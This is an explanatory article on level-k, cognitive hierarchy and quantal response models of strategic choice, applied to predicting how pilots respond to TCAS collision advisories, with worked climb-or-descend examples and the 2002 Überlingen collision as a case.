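# Level-k models of human decision-makers in safety planning, with aircraft encounters as the main case

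## What level-k reasoning is, and what pilots face when two aircraft conflict

A level-k model predicts what a person will do when the outcome also depends on what other people do. It assumes that each person reasons about the others for a small, fixed number of steps, often one or two, and derives the choice that follows. Economists developed such models in the 1990s to explain laboratory experiments. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) applied them to aviation safety by simulating how two pilots behave when their aircraft are close to colliding. This is useful for safety planning because a cockpit warning system, or an unmanned aircraft that shares the sky with piloted ones, has to be designed around some assumption about what pilots will do. If that assumption is poor, an otherwise good design can fail.

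### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several decision-makers, called players, each choose an action, and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A player's utility is a number that represents how good that player considers a result. When results are uncertain, the player's expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is the action with the highest expected utility, given a belief about what the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

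Suppose two pilots are on a collision course at the same height. Each can climb or descend, and both care only about missing each other. A pilot who expects the other to climb does best to descend, and vice versa. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which the first pilot climbs and the second descends, and another in which they do the opposite. These are equally good, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one the pilots should play. In a third equilibrium, each pilot tosses a coin, but half the time both choose the same direction and fail to avoid each other.

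Equilibrium tends to predict people's choices well when they have played similar games before. Crawford (2008) observes in the lecture slides *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"* that learning from past play requires little of the players and that experiments mostly show them converging on an equilibrium. Playing for the first time requires far more, because each player must hold a correct belief about the others without any precedent to base it on. Even someone who can work out the equilibrium may doubt that the others can, or that they expect anyone else to.

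Players' first moves can also determine which choices they eventually learn to make. Crawford cites a 1997 experiment by Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio in which people in groups of seven repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 14, with payoffs that depended on the group's median. Groups whose first median was 8 or more settled almost perfectly on 12, while the others settled on 3.

When two aircraft conflict, the pilots are close to being first-time players. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes in its booklet on cockpit collision warnings that some pilots see few of these warnings in ordinary service. Training gives them some precedent, but they usually don't know the pilot of the other aircraft.

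### The guessing game

The standard illustration of level-k reasoning is a guessing game. Nagel (1995) ran a version in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* in which all players name a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever comes closest to a fixed multiple of the average wins a prize. When the multiple is two thirds, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. To see why, suppose that some equilibrium contained positive numbers, and take the highest one that anybody would choose in it. Two thirds of the average must be below that number, so the player who chooses it would have a better chance of winning with a smaller one, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

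A player might reason quite differently. With no idea what the others will do, a fair guess at their average is 50, the middle of the range, and two thirds of 50 is 33.3. A player who expects the others to have got that far will choose two thirds of 33.3, which is 22.2. One more step gives 14.8. After k steps the number is 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 but never arrives. (A player's own number shifts the average slightly, so the exact best response is a little lower; in groups the size of Nagel's the difference is small.)

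Nagel ran ten sessions, four with a multiple of two thirds, three with one half and three with four thirds. In each session, 15 to 18 people played four rounds in a large classroom, too far apart to talk. After each round, all the numbers, their average and the target were written on the blackboard, and the winner earned 20 German marks, about 13 dollars.

In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, which had 67 players in total, the average choice was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. In the sessions with one half and with two thirds, almost half of all choices were near step 1 or step 2, and few fell between the two. For two thirds, "near" means 30 to 37 for step 1 and 20 to 25 for step 2. At most a tenth of the players went to step 3 or beyond. Anyone who played the equilibrium would almost certainly have lost, since the best number against these groups was about 25, at the top of the step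 2 range.

The sessions with four thirds help identify the starting point. Steps counted from 50 can explain the bunches that Nagel found below 100, whereas steps counted from 100 would all stay at 100 because the rules allow nothing higher.

The numbers people chose fell in later rounds. In the four two-thirds sessions, the medians began between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. The most common depth of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps, so it was mostly people's starting point that changed. Nagel found no support for the idea that their reasoning got deeper from round to round.

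Level-k theory generalises the pattern. A level-0 player is assumed to ignore what others will decide; in the guessing game, this player picks a random number or 50. A level-1 player believes everyone else is level-0 and chooses the best response to that, a level-2 player does the same believing everyone else is level-1, and so on. These beliefs can be wrong. If pilot A reasons at level-2, A treats pilot B as level-1, but B may reason at a different level.

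For Crawford, this is the model's only departure from equilibrium. Players still choose what is best given their beliefs, but they work with a simplified picture of one another. Estimates from experiments usually put most people at level-1 or level-2 and very few at level-0, which is mainly an assumption that level-1 players make about others. Even so, Crawford calls the choice of level-0 the main issue in defining such a model. Changing the 50 would change the number at every higher level.

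Nagel's players left written comments that seem to fit the level-k steps, but we cannot tell from their choices alone whether they reasoned this way. Crawford offers another explanation of the same data, in which a player might first rule out the numbers that could never be sensible, those above 66.7, and then respond to a random pick from the rest. The average of the rest is 33.3, and two thirds of that is 22.2, exactly the level-2 choice. Lee and Wolpert accordingly claim only that the procedure predicts the outcome of interactions well in the aggregate, not that people reason in levels. That is enough for a safety planner if the predictions hold in a cockpit, but a classroom game with 13 dollars at stake is weak evidence that they do.

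### Two aircraft in an encounter

Aviation keeps aircraft apart in layers. Airspace design and flight plans separate most traffic in advance, and air traffic controllers separate the rest by instruction. The last layer is automatic collision avoidance, which *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes as most active in the final minute. International rules require one such system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), on aircraft with more than 19 seats or a weight above 5,700 kg. A successor, ACAS X, has international acceptance, but TCAS remains the mandated system. Jet transports now collide in mid-air only about once in 650 million flight hours, so researchers have very few real cases to study, and most of what they know about the worst encounters comes from simulation.

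In this literature, an encounter is a situation in which two aircraft will pass dangerously close unless at least one manoeuvres. The usual measure of failure is the near mid-air collision (NMAC). Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines an NMAC as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, about once a second when a threat is near, and estimates their distance, bearing and height from the replies. It divides distance by closing speed to get the time left. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that the first alert, a spoken "traffic, traffic", comes 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude. This alert prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get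 ready. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory (RA) such as "climb, climb" follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, and the display shows the required vertical speed in green. TCAS never advises a turn, because its estimate of bearing is too rough. It does not fly the aircraft either, so the pilot has to switch off the autopilot and carry out the advice by hand.

To choose between up and down, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent and compares how much vertical distance each would leave when the aircraft are closest, favoring the direction that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. It then picks the mildest advisory that still leaves enough room. Each projection models the pilot as doing nothing for five seconds and then accelerating vertically at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, normally 1,500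 feet per minute. It assumes the other aircraft continues in a straight line. In level-k terms, this is a best response to an opponent who does not react, which has the form of a level-1 choice.

The pilot's reaction time greatly affects how far the aircraft moves vertically before the closest point. At a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared, an aircraft in level flight needs some 3 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With the shortest warning, 15 seconds, a pilot who reacts in the assumed five seconds has moved the aircraft about 210 feet by the closest point. A pilot who takes ten seconds has moved it about 85 feet, which is within the vertical limit of an NMAC if the two aircraft began at the same height and the other held its course.

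When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units also choose between the two equilibria for the pilots. The unit that first identifies a threat picks a direction and transmits it over a data link, and the other unit must then pick the opposite. If both pick the same direction at the same instant, the one with the higher transponder address reverses. So one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". Following the advice is a best response for each crew as long as it expects the other to follow too. A crew that also receives instructions from another source may not judge following the advice to be best.

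### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

That happened over southern Germany in 2002. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the events to the second. A Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet at night, under Zurich's control. At 21:34:42 UTC both crews heard the traffic alert. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev to descend quickly. The message took nearly eight seconds, and as it ended the two TCAS units issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

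The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend. The copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was "climb"; the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated the order to descend and said the other aircraft was on the right, when it was on the left. The Boeing's pilots were following their own advisory to descend, so both aircraft were going down. The Boeing then received an advisory to descend faster, and the Tupolev received one to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, a little below 35,000 feet, and all 71 people died.

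The BFU named the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against its advisory as the immediate causes. It also found underlying causes in the rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and in part contradictory, and in Zurich's night-time practice of leaving one controller at work while the other rested. Under the manufacturer's guide, pilots were to follow an advisory even against a controller's clearance. But the crew's choice, though disastrous, was consistent with the Tupolev's flight manual, in which lookout and the controller's instructions were the most important protection and TCAS was an additional aid.

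The Boeing crew, which complied with its advisory, switched off the autopilot about two seconds after receiving it, well inside the five that the design allows. The crew then eased the aircraft down, at first with a change of only about a tenth of g, and took some 14 seconds from the advisory to reach 1,500 feet per minute, compared with about eight in the standard projection. A model in which pilots either follow or do not follow an advisory would not capture this difference.

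### Why a planner wants a model of the pilot

Whether an advisory is safe depends on what the other aircraft does. "Descend" was sound advice for the Boeing if the Tupolev climbed. FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS reduces NMACs to less than a tenth of what they would be without it, but this holds only if the pilot responds as the designers assumed and the other aircraft does not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the advisory. At Überlingen, and in a near-collision in Japan the year before, a crew flew against its advisory. After these events, the designers of version 7.1 added logic to reverse advisories when two aircraft in conflict are both climbing or both descending.

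Lee and Wolpert argue that pilots rarely execute an advisory perfectly because they also act on their instruments and the view outside. Pilots may also have goals other than separation. Guidance quoted in AeroSafety World (2011) mentions crews who hesitate because of their air traffic control clearance or because they fear FAA scrutiny afterwards. In game-theoretic terms, such pilots may still be choosing their best response, given a utility function that the warning system's designers did not include.

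One way to allow for this is to test a design against several fixed kinds of pilot. For version 7.1, Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran 500,000 simulated encounters under various combinations of equipment and pilot response. Such tests show what happens if a pilot reacts in a given way, but not how pilots' reactions would change if the designer changed the advisory, the display or the behaviour of the other aircraft. A level-k model is meant to predict those changes by deriving each pilot's action from what the pilot wants, can see and expects the other pilot to do.

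## Choosing the reasoning rule and working out what it predicts

Predicting a pilot's action requires assumptions about what the pilot believes the other pilot will do and how reliably the pilot then picks the better option. Four rules from experimental economics combine these assumptions differently. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy assume that each player reasons through a few steps and then always picks the best option given their beliefs. Quantal level-k also limits players to a few steps, but they sometimes pick a worse option. Quantal response equilibrium allows the same kind of error, but requires everyone's beliefs about the others to be correct. The differences are easiest to see in a game small enough to solve by hand.

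### The climb-or-descend game

This illustration takes the earlier example of two pilots who must each climb or descend, without knowing the other's choice, and adds invented costs. The results are arithmetic, not observations of pilots. If both make the same choice they collide, which costs each of them 100. Climbing uses more fuel and costs 1 extra. Kochenderfer (2015), in the textbook *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, uses the same game with a crash that costs only 4. The utilities, with pilot A's first, are:

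| | B climbs | B descends |
|---|---|---|
| **A climbs** | −101, −101 | −1, 0 |
| **A descends** | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |

Let p be the probability that the other pilot descends. Descending then has an expected utility of −100p, and climbing has −100(1 − p) − 1. The utility of descending exceeds that of climbing by 101 − 200p, so descending is the best response whenever p is below 0.505. All four rules use this comparison but differ in where p comes from and how strictly the pilot follows the result.

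In the mixed equilibrium, each pilot descends with probability 0.505, which makes the two options equally good, and the aircraft collide just over 50% of the time. The collision rate cannot fall below 50% unless something distinguishes the two pilots. If pilots are interchangeable, a share s of them descends, and two meet at random, they collide with probability s² + (1 − s)², which equals ½ + 2(s − ½)².

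### Level-k

Write π_k(a) for the probability that a level-k player chooses action a. With m actions available and a level-0 player who picks at random, the rule is:

π_0(a) = 1/m for every action a

π_k = best response to π_(k−1), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

A player with several equally good actions picks among them at random. If α_k is the share of people at level k, and π_k(a) is the probability that a level-k player chooses action a, the predicted frequency of a is the sum of α_k × π_k(a) over all levels.

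In the climb-or-descend game, a level-1 pilot expects the other to descend with probability 0.5. The expected payoff is −50 for descending and −51 for climbing, so the pilot descends. A level-2 pilot is certain the other will descend, and so climbs. A level-3 pilot expects the other to climb, and so descends. The choices keep alternating at higher levels, so two pilots at the same level, from 1 up, always collide.

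Oddly, fuel alone determines what a level-1 pilot does. This pilot assumes the other one chooses at random, so the risk of collision is the same whether they climb or descend. The collision penalty of 100 therefore cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the fuel penalty of 1. If descending used slightly more fuel than climbing, the prediction at every level above 0 would reverse.

Suppose that 10% of pilots are at level 0, 60% at level 1 and 30% at level 2. Half of the level-0 pilots and all of the level-1 pilots descend, or 65% of all pilots. Two pilots who meet at random collide if they make the same choice, which happens with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. Most of these collisions are between pilots at the same level. Two level-1 pilots meet in 36% of encounters and two level-2 pilots in 9%, and all of these encounters end in collision. Another 19% of encounters include at least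 one level-0 pilot, and half of those end in collision.

The alternation is a known weakness of the rule. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, discuss it for a market entry game, in which many players decide at once whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. As in the encounter, each player wants to do the opposite of what the others do. Level-k predicts that odd levels enter only when there is room for more than half of the players and even levels do the reverse. Taken together, the levels' predicted entry rate changes only once, in a jump at one half. In experiments, the entry rate rises smoothly with the room available.

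### Cognitive hierarchy

Camerer and colleagues' alternative changes only the belief. A level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions, where a level-k player in the first rule expects level k − 1 alone. If f(h) is the true share at level h, the player's belief about that share is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k

and the player chooses a best response to the mixture. The player still overlooks everyone who reasons as far or further.

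For the shares themselves, Camerer and colleagues assume that each further step is harder than the last, so that the ratio f(k)/f(k − 1) shrinks in proportion to 1/k. This gives the Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

with a single parameter tau (τ), the average number of steps. They suggested 1.5 as a general-purpose value, which later estimates dispute. With tau at 1.5, the two rules give these choices in the climb-or-descend game:

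| Level | Share of pilots | Chance of a descent that a cognitive-hierarchy pilot expects | Choice under the cognitive hierarchy | Choice under level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | – | random | random |
| 1 | 33.5% | 0.50 | descend | descend |
| 2 | 25.1% | 0.80 | climb | climb |
| 3 | 12.6% | 0.55 | climb | descend |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.48 | descend | climb |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.503 | descend | descend |

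The two rules predict different choices at level 3. Under level-k, a level-3 pilot assumes the other pilot is level 2 and will climb, so the level-3 pilot descends. Under the cognitive hierarchy, the level-3 pilot also counts the many level-1 pilots, who descend. The other pilot then has a 55% chance of descending, which is enough to make climbing the better choice. If tau is above about 1.95, however, there are enough level-2 pilots that the level-3 pilot descends under this rule too.

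Under the cognitive hierarchy, 50.7% of pilots descend, against 58.7% if the same shares of pilots follow level-k. The cognitive hierarchy figure is close to the mixed equilibrium's 50.5%, although nobody in the model works out an equilibrium. Pilots at each level choose the action that too few lower-level pilots have taken, which keeps the total near equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues give the same explanation for the entry game, where total entry also comes out near equilibrium. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found this pattern in preliminary experiments and wrote that to a psychologist "it looks like magic". Players in the game choose simultaneously, but those at higher levels act as if they moved later and had watched the others.

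The correction depends on a small difference, though. The level-5 pilot descends because 0.503 is less than 0.505, a gap worth less than half a unit of utility when a collision subtracts 100. A person seems unlikely to act on it reliably.

### Noisy choice and quantal level-k

Quantal response deals with this by making an error likelier when it costs less. In its usual form, the logit, a player whose expected utility from action a is U(a) chooses it with probability

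P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / [sum of exp(λU(b)) over all actions b]

The precision parameter lambda (λ) sets how strongly utility affects a player's choice. When lambda is 0 the player chooses at random, and as lambda grows the choice approaches a best response. With two actions, the probability of each depends only on lambda and the difference between their utilities. For a level-1 pilot in the climb-or-descend game that difference is 1, so the pilot descends with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ)). This is 0.73 when lambda is 1 and about 0.51 when lambda is 0.05.

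A value of lambda can be interpreted only alongside the units of utility. If a modeller multiplies all the utilities by ten and keeps the same lambda, the model predicts that people will choose the best option more often, even though their preferences are the same. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, had to convert the payoffs of ten experiments into cents to estimate one lambda for all of them. A modeller can't directly apply a lambda estimated from laboratory payoffs in cents to pilots' decisions, where lives are at stake.

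Kochenderfer's textbook combines this choice rule with level-k reasoning and calls the result logit level-k. A level-0 player picks at random, and a level-k player makes a logit choice, believing that the others are at level k − 1. All levels use the same lambda. A later textbook chapter, *Multiagent Reasoning* (2022), calls the procedure hierarchical softmax and includes a short program for it. The program starts with every player choosing at random, then replaces each player's policy k times with a logit response to the others' previous policies.

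*Decision Making Under Uncertainty* demonstrates the rule on the traveller's dilemma, a game in which an airline has lost two identical suitcases. Each owner writes down a value from $2 to $100. If the values match, both owners are paid that amount. Otherwise, both are paid the lower value, plus $2 for the owner who wrote it and minus $2 for the other. Each owner does best by writing a dollar less than the other, down to the $2 minimum, so the only equilibrium is for both to write $2. Most people write between $97 and $100. A level-2 player with a lambda of 0.3 or 0.5 also favours high numbers, so the model is far closer than the equilibrium to what people do.

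The original version, which Stahl and Wilson published in 1994 and Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k, is more flexible. It stops at level 2 and has three precisions:

π_0 = random choice

π_1 = logit response to π_0, with precision λ_1

π_2 = logit response, with precision λ_2, to what a level-2 player expects of level 1

That expectation is also a logit response to π_0, but it uses a third precision, λ_1(2), which may be wrong. The three precisions and the shares of levels 1 and 2 give the model five parameters.

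The third precision, λ_1(2), matters a good deal. Wright and Leyton-Brown's central estimates for people in experiments were 0.16 for λ_1, 0.56 for λ_2 and only 0.05 for λ_1(2), so level-2 players seemed to think level-1 players were noisier than they were. With these values, and with the costs in the climb-or-descend game read as cents, a level-2 pilot climbs with probability 0.70. The same pilot would climb with probability 0.98 if they had a correct belief about level 1. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that the estimate is low because level-2 players allow for some level-0 players among the others, as in a cognitive hierarchy, which would look the same as believing that level-1 players are very noisy.

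For safety work, the logit has its own drawback, which is that it can predict almost no mistakes when the stakes are high. At lambda 1, a level-2 pilot who expects level 1 to descend with probability 0.73 prefers climbing by 45 units, and the predicted chance of a mistaken descent is about 2 in 10^20. Yet even when the stakes are high, people mishear instructions and move controls the wrong way. Wright and Leyton-Brown's version of plain level-k instead gives each level a fixed probability of error, regardless of how serious the error is. A modeller who needs a believable rate of slips in dangerous moments may want to use a fixed error probability alongside the logit.

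### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, put the noise into an equilibrium and left out the levels. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes a noisy choice, and every player correctly expects the noise in everyone else's. For player i, with s_(−i) standing for what the others do,

s_i = logit response to s_(−i), for all players at once

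As lambda grows, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium. When the two pilots behave alike, the condition in the climb-or-descend game is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(101 − 200p)))

Because p appears on both sides of the equation, no formula gives it directly, but a spreadsheet can solve for it quickly. When lambda is 0.05, p is 0.504.

Once lambda is above about 0.02, there are two more solutions, in which the pilots behave differently from each other. At 0.05, one pilot descends 99.3% of the time and the other less than 1%, or the reverse. These are noisy versions of the two equilibria in which one pilot climbs and the other descends, so they again leave open which pilot does which. Researchers usually take the solution they reach by starting at lambda 0, where everyone chooses at random, and raising lambda gradually. Because the two pilots are interchangeable in this game, that path can stay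 on the solution in which they behave alike.

Critics have asked whether quantal response equilibrium predicts anything. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that it can reproduce any behaviour in any game of this type unless further assumptions are made about the errors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that it does limit the possible behaviour under the usual assumption that the errors attached to different actions are independent and follow the same distribution. The climb-or-descend game supports their reply, because the equilibrium in which the pilots behave alike has them descending between 50% and 50.5% of the time for every value of lambda. It therefore cannot match the level mix described earlier, in which 65% descend.

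Data from people in a similar game are less decisive. Goeree and colleagues discuss a 1989 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which two players earned nothing if they made the same choice. If they chose differently, one earned 6 and the other 2. One option could earn a player at most 2. In the mixed equilibrium, players choose that option 25% of the time, but people chose it 37% of the time. A quantal response equilibrium with lambda at 0.4 gives about 40%, and the illustrative mix of 10% level 0, 60% level 1 and 30% level 2 gives 35%, so this percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

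### What each rule costs, and when to use it

| Rule | Belief about the others | Final choice | What the modeller must set | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | all at level k − 1 | best response | level-0, level mix | one pass, level by level |
| Cognitive hierarchy | all lower levels, in true proportions | best response | level-0, tau | one pass, keeping every lower level |
| Quantal level-k | level k − 1, perhaps with the wrong precision | noisy | level-0, level mix, one or more lambdas | one pass, with probabilities for every action |
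| Quantal response equilibrium | correct | noisy | lambda | search for a consistent solution, perhaps one of several |

Under the first three rules, the modeller computes the expected utility of every action at each level, using a belief that the previous levels have already fixed. Later levels can't change that belief, so the calculation always ends, and it gives one answer once the modeller has set level-0 and a rule for ties. By contrast, a game can have several Nash equilibria, and no known algorithm finds one quickly in every game. *Multiagent Reasoning* notes that the obvious shortcut, letting players take turns at best responses, often cycles.

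Even the simpler rules require a lot of computation when players have many actions. Wright and Leyton-Brown left out one set of experiments because its players had 200 to 800 actions each, so every round of fitting would have required computing expected values over as many as 640,000 outcomes per game. In an encounter model, each outcome also involves the flight paths of two aircraft.

The best evidence on predictive accuracy comes from the same study. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled 13,863 choices people made in 142 two-player games, fitted each rule to nine tenths of the games, and scored it by the probability it assigned to the choices in the rest. Level-k, with its fixed error rates, and the cognitive hierarchy did about equally well. Quantal response equilibrium did better than them on some of the ten data sets and worse on others. Quantal level-k, which combines limited reasoning with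 errors that become less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff, did best overall. Nash equilibrium did badly, and in 82% of the games it assigned zero probability to an action that at least one person had chosen.

They then tried variations and recommended one with two parameters. It combines cognitive-hierarchy beliefs and Poisson shares with a single lambda that every player has and knows the others have. In games not used to fit it, it predicted play better than the five-parameter original. They suggest starting with a tau of 1.12 and a lambda of 0.20, with payoffs in cents, but advise refitting the model for each application. The data came from people who were in no danger, making one-off choices from a table of payoffs, mostly among three actions.

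Fixed parameter values may be part of the problem, because people may reason further, or more carefully, in some games than in others. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) therefore compares a quantal level-k model with the same parameters in every game to versions in which a neural network sets the noise and the level for each game from its payoff table.

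Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, replace the formulas with a language model. They instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths, and chose the mixture that best matched people's choices in an earlier experiment. Then 4,500 people each played one of 1,500 new games. In the average game, the mixture assigned 1.48 times as much probability to people's actual choices as Camerer and colleagues' hierarchy did, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did. So the formulas are no longer the most accurate way to predict a first move, but they are still far easier to inspect, and a planner can run them millions of times.

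Plain level-k is a reasonable first choice for modelling pilots when most people are at levels 1 and 2 and the modeller can defend a particular level-0. It also makes it easy to trace why a simulated pilot did something. If higher levels matter and the game rewards doing the opposite of the others, the cognitive hierarchy is a better choice because its predictions don't reverse with each added level. Any model that has to fit real choices must allow for random error, since one unexpected manoeuvre would otherwise refute it. Quantal response equilibrium suits players with long experience of the same game, which pilots in a close encounter seldom have.

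### Adding opposite advisories

So far, the two pilots have been interchangeable. TCAS distinguishes them by advising one to climb and the other to descend. Suppose both pilots know that the advisories are opposite, and that a level-0 pilot follows the advisory with probability q and otherwise does the reverse.

A level-1 pilot who hears "climb" expects the other to descend with probability q. Obeying yields −100(1 − q) − 1 and disobeying yields −100q, so the pilot obeys if q is above 0.505. A pilot who hears "descend" saves fuel by obeying, so q need only be above 0.495. If q exceeds 0.505, every level-1 pilot obeys. A level-2 pilot is then certain that the other will obey and has even more reason to obey, as does a pilot at any higher level. Any two pilots at level 1 or above therefore pass each other safely. The levels no longer alternate because obeying is a best response to obeying,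 whereas descending was never a best response to descending.

Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. A shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. If each pilot is equally likely to get the "climb", the expected cost to each falls from 50.5 in the mixed equilibrium to 0.5. But it is also an equilibrium for both pilots to do the opposite of what they hear, and they also miss each other in that case. A modeller can't tell from equilibrium reasoning alone which of the two to expect, but in a level-k model the value of q determines which one is predicted.

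Pilots' decision to obey changes abruptly near q = 0.5. In the earlier mix of 10% level 0, 60% level 1 and 30% level 2, every pilot above level 0 obeys when q is 0.51 and disobeys when it is 0.49. In both cases, 9.3% of encounters end in collision. When q is between 0.495 and 0.505, level-1 pilots descend and level-2 pilots climb whatever the advisory, as they would without one.

That narrow band contains q = 0.5, the random level-0 rule that economists normally use. With that value, the model predicts that TCAS makes no difference, and 54.5% of encounters still end in collision. Assuming instead that level-0 pilots obey TCAS 90% of the time lowers the predicted collision rate to 2%. Only a tenth of the pilots in this mix are at level 0, but all the others base their choices on what they think a level-0 pilot would do, either directly or through their prediction of what a level-1 pilot would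 do.

Noise makes the change more gradual. With lambda at 0.05 and q at 0.6, level-1 pilots obey a little over 70% of the time and level-2 pilots about 91%. The assumed level-0 behavior still determines whether higher-level pilots tend to obey or disobey.

The game cannot explain why a pilot would disobey. With q above 0.505 and no noise, only level-0 pilots disobey, and they do so at the rate the modeller chose. The game leaves out reasons that real crews can have, such as a sighting through the window or a controller's instruction. Each pilot's only private information is an advisory, and each knows that the other has received the opposite one. Pilots also have no option to hold course and no penalty for leaving it, and they always collide if they make the same choice. A real pilot who thinks a collision unlikely, and would have to abandon a clearance to avoid it, may well prefer to hold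 course.

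## Setting the starting behaviour and the mix of levels

Anyone who builds a level-k model has to decide what a level-0 player does and what share of people reasons at each level. Experiments can guide both decisions, though most participants were students who chose numbers, boxes or rows of a payoff table for small sums of money.

The choice of level 0 matters even more once pilots can hold course, which the climb-or-descend game did not allow. Suppose that holding course costs nothing, descending costs 2 and climbing costs 3, and that both pilots lose a further 100 if they make the same choice and collide. (These costs are invented too.) A modeller might assume that level-0 pilots pick one of the three actions at random, or that they fly straight on out of habit. If TCAS has given the pilots opposite advisories, the modeller might instead assume that level-0 pilots follow them 90% of the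 time and otherwise hold course. With the earlier mix of 10% level 0, 60% level 1 and 30% level 2, and no noise, the predictions are:

| Level-0 pilot | Level-1 pilot | Level-2 pilot | Encounters that end in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks at random | holds course | descends | 51% |
| holds course | descends | holds course | 52% |
| usually follows the advisory | follows the advisory | holds course | 10% |

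As before, if the level-0 pilot acts at random, every action is equally risky for a level-1 pilot, who therefore takes the one that needs the least effort and holds course. If the level-0 pilot always flies straight, the level-1 pilot has to move, and does so in the direction that takes less effort. These two level-0 rules give almost the same collision rate, but 63% of pilots hold course under the first and only 40% under the second. An unmanned aircraft programmed with the wrong rule would therefore mispredict what most pilots do.

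Under the third rule, a level-1 pilot obeys the advisory because the other pilot may be one of the few who ignore it. A level-2 pilot is certain that the other will move and so does not move, which is fatal when two level-2 pilots meet. In the two-action game, however, every pilot above level 0 obeyed.

### What people do at level 0

A modeller can apply the usual random rule to any game without knowing anything about the game. But *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that the rule is often implausible. For example, if one action gives everybody a very low payoff whatever happens, hardly anyone would choose it or expect others to.

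Few researchers have tried to observe level-0 behaviour directly, and two studies that used Nagel's guessing game to do so had conflicting results. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2010) set a time limit of random length, which gave people an incentive to choose quickly, and let them revise their choice afterwards. The early choices did not differ significantly from random ones. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) had people play in pairs and send their partner a single message arguing for a number, then classified the arguments by level. Level-0 play in these messages was clearly not random.

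The first result depends on the assumption that a hurried choice is a level-0 choice, and the second on the researchers' reading of the messages. Burchardi and Penczynski also found that higher-level players' assumptions about level 0 were very similar to what level-0 players proposed. If this holds in the cockpit, a model builder could learn where pilots' reasoning starts by watching pilots who don't consider the other crew.

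For games in which nobody has made such observations, Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for a general recipe. In the published version of their work, *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2019), they considered six rules of thumb that a player could apply to a payoff table without asking what the other player wants. Four proved useful: choose the action with the best possible outcome, the one with the least bad worst outcome, the one that could lead to the most equal payoffs, or the one that would be best if both players did the same. The probability that a level-0 player chooses action a is then proportional to

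w_0 + [sum of w_f × f(a) over the rules f]

Here w_f is the weight of rule f, and w_0 is the weight left for random choice. The value of f(a) is 1 if the rule recommends only action a and 0 if it does not recommend a. A rule that recommends several actions divides a total value of 1 among them, and a rule that recommends every action is left out.

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested this on the 142 games of their earlier comparison. The richer level 0 improved the predictions of all three models: level-k, the cognitive hierarchy, and the cognitive hierarchy with noisy choice. The two models without noisy choice improved most and then predicted nearly as well as the third. Among the rules, equality of payoffs had by far the largest weight, followed by the best possible outcome, but random choice kept nearly half of the total weight. Adding the two remaining rules, one minimising regret and the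 other maximising the players' joint payoff, made the model fit the training games better but predict new games worse. Letting the rules take account of how good each outcome was, instead of only which action ranked first, improved the predictions further and left almost no role for random choice.

In the two-action game, the recipe reverses every prediction from the random rule. The equality rule drops out, because either action can lead to equal payoffs. The other three rules all favour descending, since it saves one unit of fuel. If random choice has a weight of 0.5 and these three rules have 0.25 between them, a level-0 pilot descends 60% of the time. That is above the threshold of 0.505, so a level-1 pilot now climbs and a level-2 pilot descends. A combined weight of just over 0.01 would be enough to cause this reversal. Real pilots' choices are unlikely to depend on such a small saving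 in fuel, so this result suggests that the payoff table leaves out whatever guides a pilot's first reaction.

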